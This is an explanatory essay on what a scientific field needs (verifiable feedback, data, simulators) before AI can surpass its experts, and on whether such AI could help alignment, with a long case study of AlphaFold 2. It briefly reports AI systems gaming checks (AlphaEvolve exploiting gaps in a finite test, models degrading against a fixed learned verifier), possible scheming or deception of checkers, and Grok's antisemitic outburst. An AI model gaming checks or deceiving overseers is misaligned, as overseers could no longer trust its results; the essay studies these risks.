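# Verifiable feedback, data and simulators as prerequisites for AI that surpasses experts in one science

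## Why would AI that excels at one science help with alignment?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers or users intend. It arises because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour as instructions. In training, a program adjusts billions of internal numbers until the outputs look right, and nobody can read off from those numbers what the system will do in a situation that its training never covered. In one crude failure in 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could back them up, and Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retell the episode in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.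 Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for over twenty years. They worry about superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at practically everything, because there might be nobody left to correct it after a failure.

One approach to alignment is to build a domain-superhuman AI, meaning one that is better than the best human experts in one scientific field, regardless of its abilities in others. People would use this AI to obtain some technology, then use that technology to solve alignment themselves rather than ask an AI to solve it.

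Four technologies or fields come up most often. Human intelligence enhancement would raise people's cognitive ability, for instance through their genes, until they could do research that is now out of reach. Brain emulation would copy a human brain into software in enough detail for the copy to think. Molecular engineering would build machines molecule by molecule, and these might help with enhancement or emulation. An AI for formal mathematics would write proofs that a computer can check line by line, in the hope that part of alignment can be reduced to proving theorems.

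These differ a good deal in how directly they would help. Arbital, an alignment wiki to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, sets a high standard in its entry *Pivotal act*. Curing cancer does not meet it, because alignment would be no nearer. Neither does an expensive treatment that adds five IQ points but works unreliably on people who are already very smart. Emulation does meet it. In the entry's example, fifty researchers copied into software and running 10,000 times faster than life could fit a century of work into less than four days, though they might still fail to solve alignment.

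Formal mathematics looks like the least helpful science for alignment. In Arbital's dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, one speaker imagines that MIRI had always owned a perfect theorem-proving box. He says some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own would be ahead by only a week or a month, because most of its work is thinking up the theorems.

### How a machine learns a science

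Whether an AI can surpass the experts in a field depends on what it can learn from. The simplest case is learning from labelled examples, such as ten thousand photographs of mushrooms, each with a species name from an expert. A program guesses the species in each photograph, compares its guess with the expert's label, and adjusts itself to guess more accurately. The labels are the ground truth, meaning correct answers established independently of the program. If the expert mislabelled the death caps, the program will learn to mislabel them too.

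Reinforcement learning needs scores instead of labels. A child learning to shoot a basketball keeps throwing and gradually repeats the motions that put the ball in. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess in this way by playing against itself. It helped that the result of a chess game is never in doubt. According to teaching notes from the University of Notre Dame, AlphaZero's makers reported that it overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training.

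A verifier is any procedure that assigns the score. A finished sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to solve, and when checking is that quick, a program can try millions of answers and keep the good ones. But when the verifier is a person, the score can be no better than that person's judgement. Situational Awareness' *Superalignment*, written in 2024, gives the example of a human rater who has to say whether a piece of code contains a security backdoor. If the rater cannot tell, they cannot reward the safe version over the unsafe one.

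Sometimes checking an answer depends on what happens in the physical world. A simulator can compute how the real system would behave. A flight simulator, for example, lets a trainee pilot crash ten times in a morning. Without a simulator, someone has to run the experiment. An experimental loop is one full round of proposing, running, measuring and learning. A baker who adds more water to the dough, bakes it, tastes the bread and adjusts the recipe can complete one or two loops a day. A winemaker completes only one a year, because greater skill can't make the grapes ripen sooner.

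### MIRI's case for the detour

In the supplement, under the question *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares express a low opinion of the alignment field, including their own colleagues. They think alignment is solvable, but that researchers today are roughly where the alchemists were. Alchemists who felt sure they were close to making gold were no closer than the others, and Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment researchers' confidence in their own solutions is similarly weak evidence of success. In most sciences, researchers who are wrong eventually learn this from their results. Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that at least part of alignment theory has to work on the first high-stakes attempt, so researchers can't rely on learning from a disaster.

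If people can't solve alignment, a natural alternative is to have an AI do it. OpenAI announced a plan to do this in 2023. According to the podcast host's summary in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever would build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level, use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, and finish within four years. The team has since collapsed, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe that Anthropic, which one of the team's members joined, now relies on much the same idea.

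Yudkowsky and Soares have two objections to using AI to solve alignment. First, an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be clever enough to be dangerous. Second, developers have nothing to train it on. They lack both the correctly labelled alignment proposals needed for supervised learning and the verifier needed for reinforcement learning. They could keep sending proposals back until they found no more flaws, but this would yield proposals too complicated for them to fault, which may be as flawed as ever. Whether alignment really lacks ground truth to this degree is disputed, and much of the case for first building AI that excels at another science depends on it.

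Enhanced humans are supposed to avoid both objections. They would have the same kind of brain and the same basic emotions as everyone else, so their motives would be far less mysterious than an AI's. Yudkowsky and Soares still worry about power grabs, and want slow enhancement, visibly altruistic candidates and well-designed institutions. Enhanced humans might also need less outside correction. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks made its effects plain. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might catch themselves rationalising, and stop expecting a clever idea to work when it will not.

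The argument depends mostly on this last claim, which is a conjecture, and there is no one to test it on. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2025), a strong supporter of enhancement, concedes that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs. He expects that to be harder when the danger looks concrete and near, and he thinks smarter people see it that way sooner.

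The two authors mention AI only briefly in their argument: "Carefully targeted biotech-focused AI might also help accelerate the work." They don't elaborate, but their reasoning is presumably that biology provides feedback they think alignment lacks, since a laboratory can test whether an edited gene did what a model predicted. The detour would then let AI work on a problem whose solutions can be checked, and leave alignment, whose solutions can't be, to better minds.

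On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that enhancement would come too late to save anyone if the decisive breakthrough in AI arrived in 2028 or 2032. The plan needs a large number of enhanced researchers with years or decades to work, so frontier AI development would have to be shut down first. Even then, they call it "very uncertain" whether the plan would work. They offer it as the most promising of several options that deserve more funding than they get. The full proposal, which centres on a domain-superhuman AI, therefore goes some way beyond anything MIRI has endorsed.

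### Objections to the plan

The most direct rival view is that AI can do alignment research itself. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees "a real shot" at this on three conditions. People must learn to evaluate the research, including the parts they can't test or check formally. They must prevent AIs from scheming to undermine the work, or get good work out of them even if they do scheme. And they must put in enough time, data and computing power. He finds failure on any of these "unfortunately plausible". But he thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, which humanity has a decent record of judging, and his doubts are about the conceptual part. If he is right, building AI that excels at another science first is a very indirect way to make progress on alignment.

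Others doubt that the emergency exists. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a tool comparable to electricity or the internet, and hold that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* disagrees less sharply. It accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but finds no good grounds for Yudkowsky's near-certainty. On that view, the risk is smaller, so a worldwide halt followed by decades of biology is harder to justify.

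Enhancement might also make matters worse. Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement, sets out the case in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Exploratory AI research depends on difficult new ideas, so extra brainpower would speed it up greatly. Regulation would speed up less because it depends more on explaining the danger and giving people time to take it in. If enhancement were open to everyone, as he assumes it would have to be, AI research could advance faster than regulators could respond. He does not believe every argument on his list, but some give him "real pause".

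The most common objection is timing. Under the forum post *New cause area*, one commenter calculates that an enhanced child born today would not be doing research for 20 to 25 years, and concludes that working on alignment directly makes more sense. The original poster replies that nobody should be highly confident of superhuman AI within 15 years, and that having enhancement in 40 years instead of 50 might lower the risk by about a percentage point, which the poster considers a lot. Other commenters object to the whole subject because they see it as a revival of eugenics and because the inventors would have no say in how governments used the technology.

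### Narrow models, and general models pointed at one field

A domain-superhuman AI can be either narrow or general. Developers train a narrow model for a single kind of task, such as playing board games (AlphaZero) or predicting the shapes of proteins (AlphaFold). A general model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, learns from text on nearly every subject, and users then apply it to a particular field.

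Much of the proposal's appeal comes from narrow AI. The essay *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* states the hope most strongly (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across the board). It argues that AlphaFold doesn't need a model of a world that contains AlphaFold, so it will never try to seize power or preserve itself, and that many such systems together could still do almost anything people want from AI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a similar argument in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He would permit AI that is highly autonomous, highly general or highly capable, take great care with systems that approach all three at once, and forbid those that reach all three. He calls the permitted systems "Tool AI". Physicists and biologists would use them to speed up their own work, though cures would arrive later than they might have, which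 he counts as a real drawback. He also wants developers to prove mathematically that a person can always shut a system down, but such proofs are currently possible only for short programs and simple properties. Asked whether people could manage such tools, Aguirre answers with "a clear...maybe". He wants to do without superhuman general AI, at least for a long while, rather than use Tool AI as a step towards aligning it.

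MIRI accepts part of this. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky called for a worldwide end to large training runs and considered one exception, for AIs trained only on biology and biotechnology and never on text from the internet. He would drop the exception at once if it complicated the ban. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) sketches how someone might build such an AI. A weak AI would read medical papers and translate the facts into a special-purpose language, leaving out whatever the papers reveal about their authors and the wider world. A second AI would train only on those facts. The developers would stop at the first warning sign instead of trying to patch it away.

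The note predicts that this will only gain time. It describes facts in medicine as "shadows cast by a larger world" and argues that an AI that keeps improving at medicine will eventually begin to reason about that world. Programming, AI research, human psychology and game theory would make an AI dangerous sooner, so the note proposes keeping those subjects out of the training data. MIRI would still prefer that nobody try, and says it can count on one or two hands the people it would trust to run such a project.

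Events in mathematics have made the narrow route look less natural. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers thin out. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers and confirmed it the next day. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) notes that Claude is a large language model. It is a general system that Alpöge directed at one problem, and by late 2026 general models lead in mathematics. Anyone who wants the best AI mathematician therefore also gets a programmer with a wide knowledge of human psychology,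 which is close to the combination MIRI's sketch tries to avoid.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis alarmed Yudkowsky, even though Arbital had long listed such a proof, along with a cure for cancer, among the feats that would leave alignment unsolved. In a comment reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he explained that the same methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and that building better AI is one of the things people can test.

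## What must a field offer before AI can surpass its experts?

Yudkowsky's phrase "anything you can definitely test" is a rough answer to the question of which sciences AI will master first. Several AI researchers have published more detailed lists, which overlap a good deal but differ on whether a field needs fast checks or whether a large stock of past results is enough.

### The published criteria

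Demis Hassabis headed Google DeepMind when he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), he named three features that make a problem suitable for AI:

- a massive combinatorial search space, meaning that answers are combinations of many small choices and far too numerous to try one by one
- a clear objective function, meaning a number that ranks better answers above worse ones
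- lots of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both

The board game Go has about 10^170 possible positions, and a typical protein could in principle fold into about 10^300 shapes. Hassabis described one approach to both problems, in which the system learns a model from data or simulation and then uses it to choose the few possibilities worth exploring. A large search space is one of the requirements because it gives AI an advantage over people, whereas a chemist with only forty candidate molecules can test them all.

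The AI researcher Jason Wei considers ease of verification by far the most important condition. His "verifier's law", set out in July 2025 in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". In his view, a good check is objective (everyone agrees on what counts as a good solution), fast (it takes seconds), scalable (many checks can run at once), low in noise (the score closely follows true quality) and continuous (it gives grades, not just a pass or fail).

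The need for continuous scores is the least obvious of these. A login screen checks passwords objectively, instantly and without error, but it rejects a guess with one wrong character just as it rejects gibberish, so guessers don't improve with practice. In contrast, one of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. A computer can measure any proposed packing in a moment, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon gets a slightly better score. Wei's example at the other extreme is a new diet of bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test.

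Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, offered a shorter list in a November 2025 post quoted by Simon Willison (2025). Karpathy asks how far an AI can "practice" a task. The environment must be resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (something can score each attempt). Wei doesn't mention resetting, perhaps because software is easy to reset. But in medicine, nobody can return a patient to their condition before the treatment.

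*A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind essay, draws on more than two dozen interviews to list nine ingredients of successful AI projects in science. Most concern how to run a project, but problem selection, evaluations and data depend heavily on the field. The essay repeats Hassabis's criteria for problem selection and adds that a good problem yields intermediate results. If a problem is too hard, every early attempt fails equally and the developers learn nothing from the scores.

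Griffin and colleagues draw their advice on evaluations partly from weather forecasting. DeepMind's forecasters found that a model could score well by being vague. If a model predicts a storm slightly to the east of where it strikes, the usual metrics penalise it once for missing the storm and again for predicting one that never came. A model that predicts some rain across the whole region is penalised less. The team therefore followed its simple progress metric with more than 1,300 others, and tested whether the forecasts helped with practical tasks such as predicting a cyclone's track. Griffin and colleagues also point out that a field may have produced plenty of data without making it usable. Laboratories discard some results for lack of stable funding, and decades of data from publicly funded fusion experiments remain unreleased.

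The lists seem to conflict over protein folding. The field fails Wei's test of speed because determining one new structure in the laboratory can take years, but it passes Hassabis's test because biologists had already worked out about 170,000 structures. Wei's observation that people can prepare checks in advance, as an examiner does by writing an answer key, resolves the conflict, because an archive of old experiments can serve as the answer key. A field therefore needs quick access to correct answers during training, which an archive can provide even when new experiments are slow. But an archive only covers questions similar to those that earlier researchers asked.

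### How each resource produces learning

A model learns from labelled data by correcting its prediction errors, as with the mushroom photographs. After each wrong guess, the training program slightly adjusts each of the model's internal numbers in the direction that reduces the error. A model trained on experts' labels also learns the experts' mistakes, but one trained on measured melting points may predict them better than any chemist.

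In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim distinguishes two ways a verifier can produce results. The first is to search for an answer to the problem people want solved, as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does. A language model writes many variations on a computer program, an evaluator runs and scores each one, and the better programs become the starting point for the next round. The second is to train a model by reinforcement learning on other problems with known answers, in the hope that the skill will carry over. A competition maths problem is trivial to check with an answer key, but without one, checking a bare final answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. A field can therefore be good for training an AI even if people can't be sure that the AI's answer to a new question is right.

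With a simulator, a model needs only computing time to practise. The rules of chess and Go are a perfect simulator, which is why AlphaZero could learn both games just by playing against itself. A simulator of a physical system is only as accurate as its equations, and a model that practises in it will learn their errors along with the physics.

The experimental loop also lets a model choose the measurement it would learn most from, whereas a fixed dataset contains only what earlier researchers happened to measure. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) measured this advantage in a toy setting where the task was to write short programs. Running a program revealed its true quality, and a learned model predicted that quality without running it. Training the predictor on results from the programs it currently rated highest improved it about ten times as efficiently as training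 it on results from random programs. It also worked much better than using the programs with the most uncertain predictions. This makes sense because people will pick the top-rated candidate, so an error about its quality does the most harm.

### Which resources can replace one another

Simulators are the most versatile of these prerequisites because an accurate one can generate labelled data, score proposed answers and let an AI practise without a laboratory. DeepMind had little data when it began working on fusion, and Griffin and colleagues credit a fast, accurate simulator from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology Lausanne with making up for the shortage.

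A verifier can also make up for missing data. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, reached superhuman play at Go without learning from human games. Developers can have a model generate many answers, keep those that pass the check, and train the model on them. The model must succeed occasionally from the start, since otherwise it would have no correct answers to train on.

Building a verifier from data is harder than using a verifier to generate data. With enough scored examples, developers can train a model to predict the scores and use it as a verifier, but a learned verifier tends to fail when a search relies on it heavily. Developers also can't rely on a good solver to check answers, because it may find only some of the right answers and could reject the rest. Kim points out that any verifier can become a solver, given unlimited computing time, if developers add a program that searches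 for answers it accepts.

AI-generated data can partly replace measurements. DeepMind trained AlphaProteo, which designs proteins, on more than 100 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, along with experimental ones. This efficiently passes on what AlphaFold 2 learned, but the predicted structures can't correct AlphaFold 2's mistakes. Only experiments can supply ground truth about a part of nature that nobody has measured and no trusted equations describe.

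### What an accurate check is worth

How much does it matter if a check is fast but not very accurate? Suppose a laboratory has N candidates, scores them all with a cheap check, and keeps the one with the highest score. Let P be a candidate's score and G its true quality. Assume that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between them is r. Drug researchers call this correlation the check's predictive validity. The true quality is then

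G = r × P + √(1 − r²) × Z

where Z is everything about the candidate's quality that the score misses. Z is independent of P, so picking the candidate with the highest P reveals nothing about its Z, which averages zero. This leaves

expected true quality of the winner = r × E[max of N]

where E[max of N] is the average value of the highest of N draws from the bell curve. Reddy and Karmakar prove the formula and confirm it by simulation to within about a hundredth of a standard deviation. The maximum grows slowly. Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, puts it at 1.54 for ten draws and only 6.45 for ten billion. Multiplying by r gives the winner's expected quality, in standard deviations above the average candidate:

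| Correlation of check with true quality | 10 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (perfect) | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

With a strong check (r = 0.9), picking the best of ten candidates gives one about 1.4 standard deviations above average, which is better than roughly 92% of them. With a weak check (r = 0.3), the pick is only 1.0 standard deviations above average from a thousand candidates and 1.5 from a million. The weak check would need about 300,000 candidates to match the strong check's result with ten, because the gain is proportional to r but grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

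Reddy and Karmakar derive a rule of thumb from this. To match a perfect check on N candidates, a check with correlation r needs about N^(1/r²) candidates, or N⁴ when r = 0.5. The rule holds only for very large N and overstates the number needed when N is small. For ten candidates it gives 10,000, but the exact formula gives fewer than 600. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, reached a similar conclusion about drug discovery with a related model, in which raising the correlation by 0.1 could outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in candidates screened.

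All this assumes that the candidates are independent draws, that both curves are normal, and that the score is as informative about extreme candidates as about ordinary ones. The last assumption is the most likely to fail under hard optimisation, which keeps only the extremes. If a check's errors are usually tiny but occasionally enormous, the top scorer among ten candidates is probably good, but the top scorer among a million is probably the one with the largest error.

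This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The effect depends on how common huge errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a normal distribution, the check loses its value only very slowly as selection gets stricter. If they follow a power law, under which huge errors are much more frequent, higher scores can come to mean lower quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that with such heavy-tailed errors, optimising as hard as possible can be no better than not optimising at all.

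Reddy and Karmakar observed this in a toy setting. Their accurate check ran each program on eight inputs and counted the correct outputs, while their learned check used only the list of operations in the program. Selecting the best of 2,048 programs with the accurate check raised the average share of correct outputs from 8% to 83%. With the learned check, performance peaked at around 512 candidates and fell back to 10% by 2,048, even though the scores kept rising. In a second setting with a much larger variety of programs, performance under the weak check levelled off instead of falling. The formula can also be too pessimistic. Some language models used as judges had a correlation of only about 0.12 with true quality, yet delivered 74% of what a perfect check would have at 32 candidates, because they identified the very best answers well. The table is therefore a guide to how much accuracy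 matters, not a forecast for any particular field.

A search can also find flaws in a check that looks accurate. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Some problems required a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, but the check could test only a finite set of points. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited the gaps between those points and produced a high-scoring answer that did not solve the problem.

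One remedy is to keep supplying ground truth. When Reddy and Karmakar trained a language model by reinforcement learning against a fixed learned verifier, its true performance on coding tasks fell by 90%. Regularly updating the verifier with a small stream of real test results kept true performance six times as high as with the fixed verifier. This is encouraging for laboratory sciences, where experiments too slow to score every candidate might still keep a faster check accurate, as long as somebody goes on running them.

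### Is checking easier than solving?

Much of the appeal of Wei's law comes from everyday experience, where judging a meal is easier than cooking one. Computer science has a formal counterpart in NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that some of these problems are far slower to solve. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so even if the experts are right, it doesn't follow that problems in general are easier to check than to solve.

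Some solutions are harder to check than to produce. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. It is easy to multiply two large prime numbers, but very hard for someone who sees only the product to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

Alignment researchers disagree about how much such cases matter. Optimists reply that a customer can ask for evidence along with the answer. Whoever multiplied the primes can supply them, and the customer can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. They add that once someone points out a security flaw in software, others can usually confirm it quickly. Sceptics answer that confirming a flaw is much easier than confirming that none remain, and that a single hidden backdoor is enough to make software insecure.

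The sceptics' argument is strongest when whoever supplies the answer may be trying to deceive the checker. It is weaker in chemistry than in judging the work of an untrustworthy AI, because molecules have no intent to deceive. It still applies to chemistry to some extent, since selecting hard for high scores also selects for errors that the check misses.

Experiments with language models suggest that the gap between checking and solving varies by subject. In *When Does Verification Pay Off*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much accuracy improved when a model filtered the proposed answers. Filtering helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles such as sudoku. It did little for factual recall, where a model that doesn't know the fact can't recognise it either. Models also gained little from checking their own answers, and stronger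 models were more likely to accept their own mistakes. For looking facts up, by contrast, *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) found that checking an answer took fewer steps than finding it on most hard web-search tasks, and that the difference grew with the difficulty of the task.

### Did people infer the criteria from hand-picked problems?

Wei supports his law by observing that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But he also says that a benchmark without a good check would be unlikely to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because it leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks on which to test AI. The law's wording also makes it hard to refute, because if AI fails at an easily checked task, a defender can say that the task was not "possible to solve".

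Hassabis's list has a similar weakness. Griffin and colleagues write that DeepMind looks for problems that have those features before it starts, so its successes will have them too. Those successes don't show what would have happened on the problems it passed over.

The same pattern extends well beyond DeepMind. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find the papers that relied on AI among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. These papers covered a range of topics about 5% narrower than the rest and clustered where data were abundant. Neither a topic's funding priority nor the impact of earlier work on it explained much of where scientists used AI. So when AI succeeds mostly in data-rich areas, it is partly because scientists have mostly tried it there.

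A fairer test would start from a set of problems and report every result. Georgiev and colleagues come close by describing all 67 of their problems, including those on which AlphaEvolve fell short of the best known answer. It fell short on these even though a computer could score its attempts, so a usable check was not sufficient. AlphaEvolve did best when the score improved smoothly as the answers got better, which supports Wei's preference for continuous scores. For instance, when the goal was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch, scoring the distances between them worked better than counting how many touched. The system also did much better with advice from a mathematician who knew the particular problem, a condition that neither Hassabis nor Wei lists. Georgiev and colleagues judged AlphaEvolve good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably the wrong tool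 for problems that need a deep new idea.

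## Why did it work for protein folding?

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 outperformed every other method of predicting protein structures, although biologists had neither a fast experiment nor a usable simulator to train it with. They did have a public archive of measured structures, built up over almost fifty years, and a regular blind test, which compared predictions with measured structures that had not yet been published.

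A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do. An antibody, for example, can hold on to a virus because part of its surface fits part of the virus's. Genes specify the order of the amino acids, so biologists can learn this sequence cheaply by reading DNA. Measuring a protein's shape is much harder. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) puts the work at months to years per structure. At the time, biologists knew the shapes of around 100,000 different proteins and the sequences of billions.

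*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts how the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that, under the right conditions, a protein's sequence contains the information it needs to fold. This gave researchers reason to hope that a computer could predict a protein's structure from its sequence. The obvious plan was to simulate the physics, but that took too much computing power even for medium-sized proteins, and nobody had an accurate enough model of the forces involved. The alternative was to learn from structures that people had already measured.

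### The Protein Data Bank

The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures. Before the internet, researchers had to mail boxes of punched cards or magnetic tapes to share a structure, as *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource* describes.

At first, scientists could publish a structure without depositing it. *The data universe of structural biology* describes how a campaign in the 1980s changed this. Richard Dickerson wrote to colleagues and journals, and Fred Richards collected almost 200 signatures on a petition. In 1989, the International Union of Crystallography published guidelines that asked scientists to deposit their coordinates (the position of each atom) and allowed them to keep the data private for a while. Journals took some time to follow, but virtually all that publish such structures now require a deposit.

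The archive grew from 507 structures at the end of 1990 to 13,589 ten years later, according to *Impact of structural biologists and the Protein Data Bank*. The new deposition rule wasn't the only cause, because better X-ray sources and other technical advances arrived in the same decade. But a compulsory archive is more useful for machine learning than a voluntary one, since it also includes structures their owners would have preferred to keep private.

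According to *Worldwide Protein Data Bank biocuration supporting open access*, professional curators review every deposit to the Protein Data Bank. They check it for internal consistency and scientific errors, and put it into standard vocabulary. A model trained on the archive therefore has fewer mistakes to learn.

AlphaFold 2 trained on structures released in the Protein Data Bank by 30 April 2018. At about that time, *RCSB Protein Data Bank*, an article about the archive's American branch, estimated that replacing the archive's contents would cost more than $13 billion. Burley, Bhikadiya and colleagues (2022), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)*, estimated about $20 billion for nearly 200,000 structures, assuming $100,000 each. At the same price, the earlier figure corresponds to roughly 130,000 structures. DeepMind could download all of them for free, and training a model on them then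 took about eleven days on 64 of Google's AI chips.

### The blind test

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. CASP (2026) describes how a round works:

1. Laboratories that expect to finish measuring a structure soon tell the organisers.
2. The organisers publish the sequence but not the structure.
3. Research teams submit their predictions before the laboratories release their measurements.
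4. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the category they judge, compare the predictions with the measurements.
5. The organisers publish the predictions and scores, and the teams have to describe their methods.

Entrants can't look up the answers or pick proteins that suit their method. The test is also cheap to run, because laboratories were going to measure these structures anyway.

CASP's main score for single proteins is GDT_TS. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as it can and counts how many amino acids are near their true positions. The score is

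GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of the measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) If a prediction places 50% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8, it scores 77.5 out of 100. The four cut-offs mean that even a poor prediction scores higher when it improves a little, which is the kind of graded signal that Wei recommends.

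According to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026), assessors in the early rounds mostly wanted to know whether the methods were useful at all. The first successes used a template, the known structure of a similar protein, which usually shared at least 40% of its amino acids with the protein being predicted. Without a template, methods worked only for very small proteins.

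DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018. CASP can rank teams by adding up how many standard deviations each of their predictions is above the average entry. *Before and after AlphaFold2* reports that the first AlphaFold scored 52.8 on the hardest targets and the runner-up 36.6. AlphaFold 2, a completely different program, won the 2020 round by much more, scoring 244.0 over all targets against 92.1 for the second team, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. Its median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. The median GDT_TS of the best prediction for each target that year was above 90.

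### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 learned from sequences as well as structures. Most proteins have relatives in other species with somewhat different sequences but nearly the same shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and a mutation makes one larger, the protein may stop working unless another mutation makes the other smaller. Across thousands of species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. Positions that change together are probably close in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain.

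Cheap sequencing had made this second source of data enormous. For AlphaFold 2, DeepMind used a purpose-built database of about 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families, including sequences collected from soil and seawater. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 relatives, but relatives beyond the first hundred helped little. Removing two large collections of environmental sequences lowered the average CASP score by 6.1 points. Most proteins were hardly affected, but a few lost 20 points or more.

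AlphaFold 2 first lines up the relatives' sequences in a table, one per row, so that matching positions share a column. It keeps a second table, called the pair representation, with a row and a column for every amino acid in the protein. Each cell contains information about how two amino acids are placed relative to each other. The program passes both tables through 48 processing blocks, and in each block it uses each table to update the other.

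The designers built some geometry into these updates. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A can't be more than 10 ångströms from C. The program therefore treats groups of three amino acids in the pair table as triangles, and uses two sides to correct the third. This means it doesn't have to learn from examples that the three distances constrain each other.

A second part of the program, the structure module, turns the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and rotates them in steps. It may break the chain along the way, which lets it adjust every part of the protein at once. DeepMind designed the module so that rotating the whole protein doesn't affect the calculation, because otherwise the program would have had to learn that a rotated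 protein is still the same protein. Finally, the program feeds its answer back through the whole network several times to refine it.

DeepMind also enlarged the training set with the program's own predictions. A first version predicted structures for about 356,000 sequences, and the team kept the predictions with the highest confidence. They then trained a new version from scratch, taking three quarters of its examples from these predictions and a quarter from the Protein Data Bank. To stop the new version from copying the old one, they gave it only part of each protein and fewer related sequences. Training on the predictions made the new version considerably more accurate. The method depends on the program's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, and the two had a correlation of 0.76 on 10,795 protein chains that it had not trained on.

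### Was it the data or the design?

AlphaFold 2's rivals in 2020 could also use the Protein Data Bank, yet the best of them had a median error almost three times as large, so the data alone was not sufficient. Jumper and colleagues say that building knowledge of geometry and physics into the program's structure made it learn "far more efficiently" from limited data. They also removed parts of the program to see how much each contributed to its accuracy. *Starting at Go* interprets the results as showing that many mechanisms each contributed, so no single one explains the success. The designers still left plenty for the program to learn. For instance, they gave it no rule for scoring hydrogen bonds, but it built them well.

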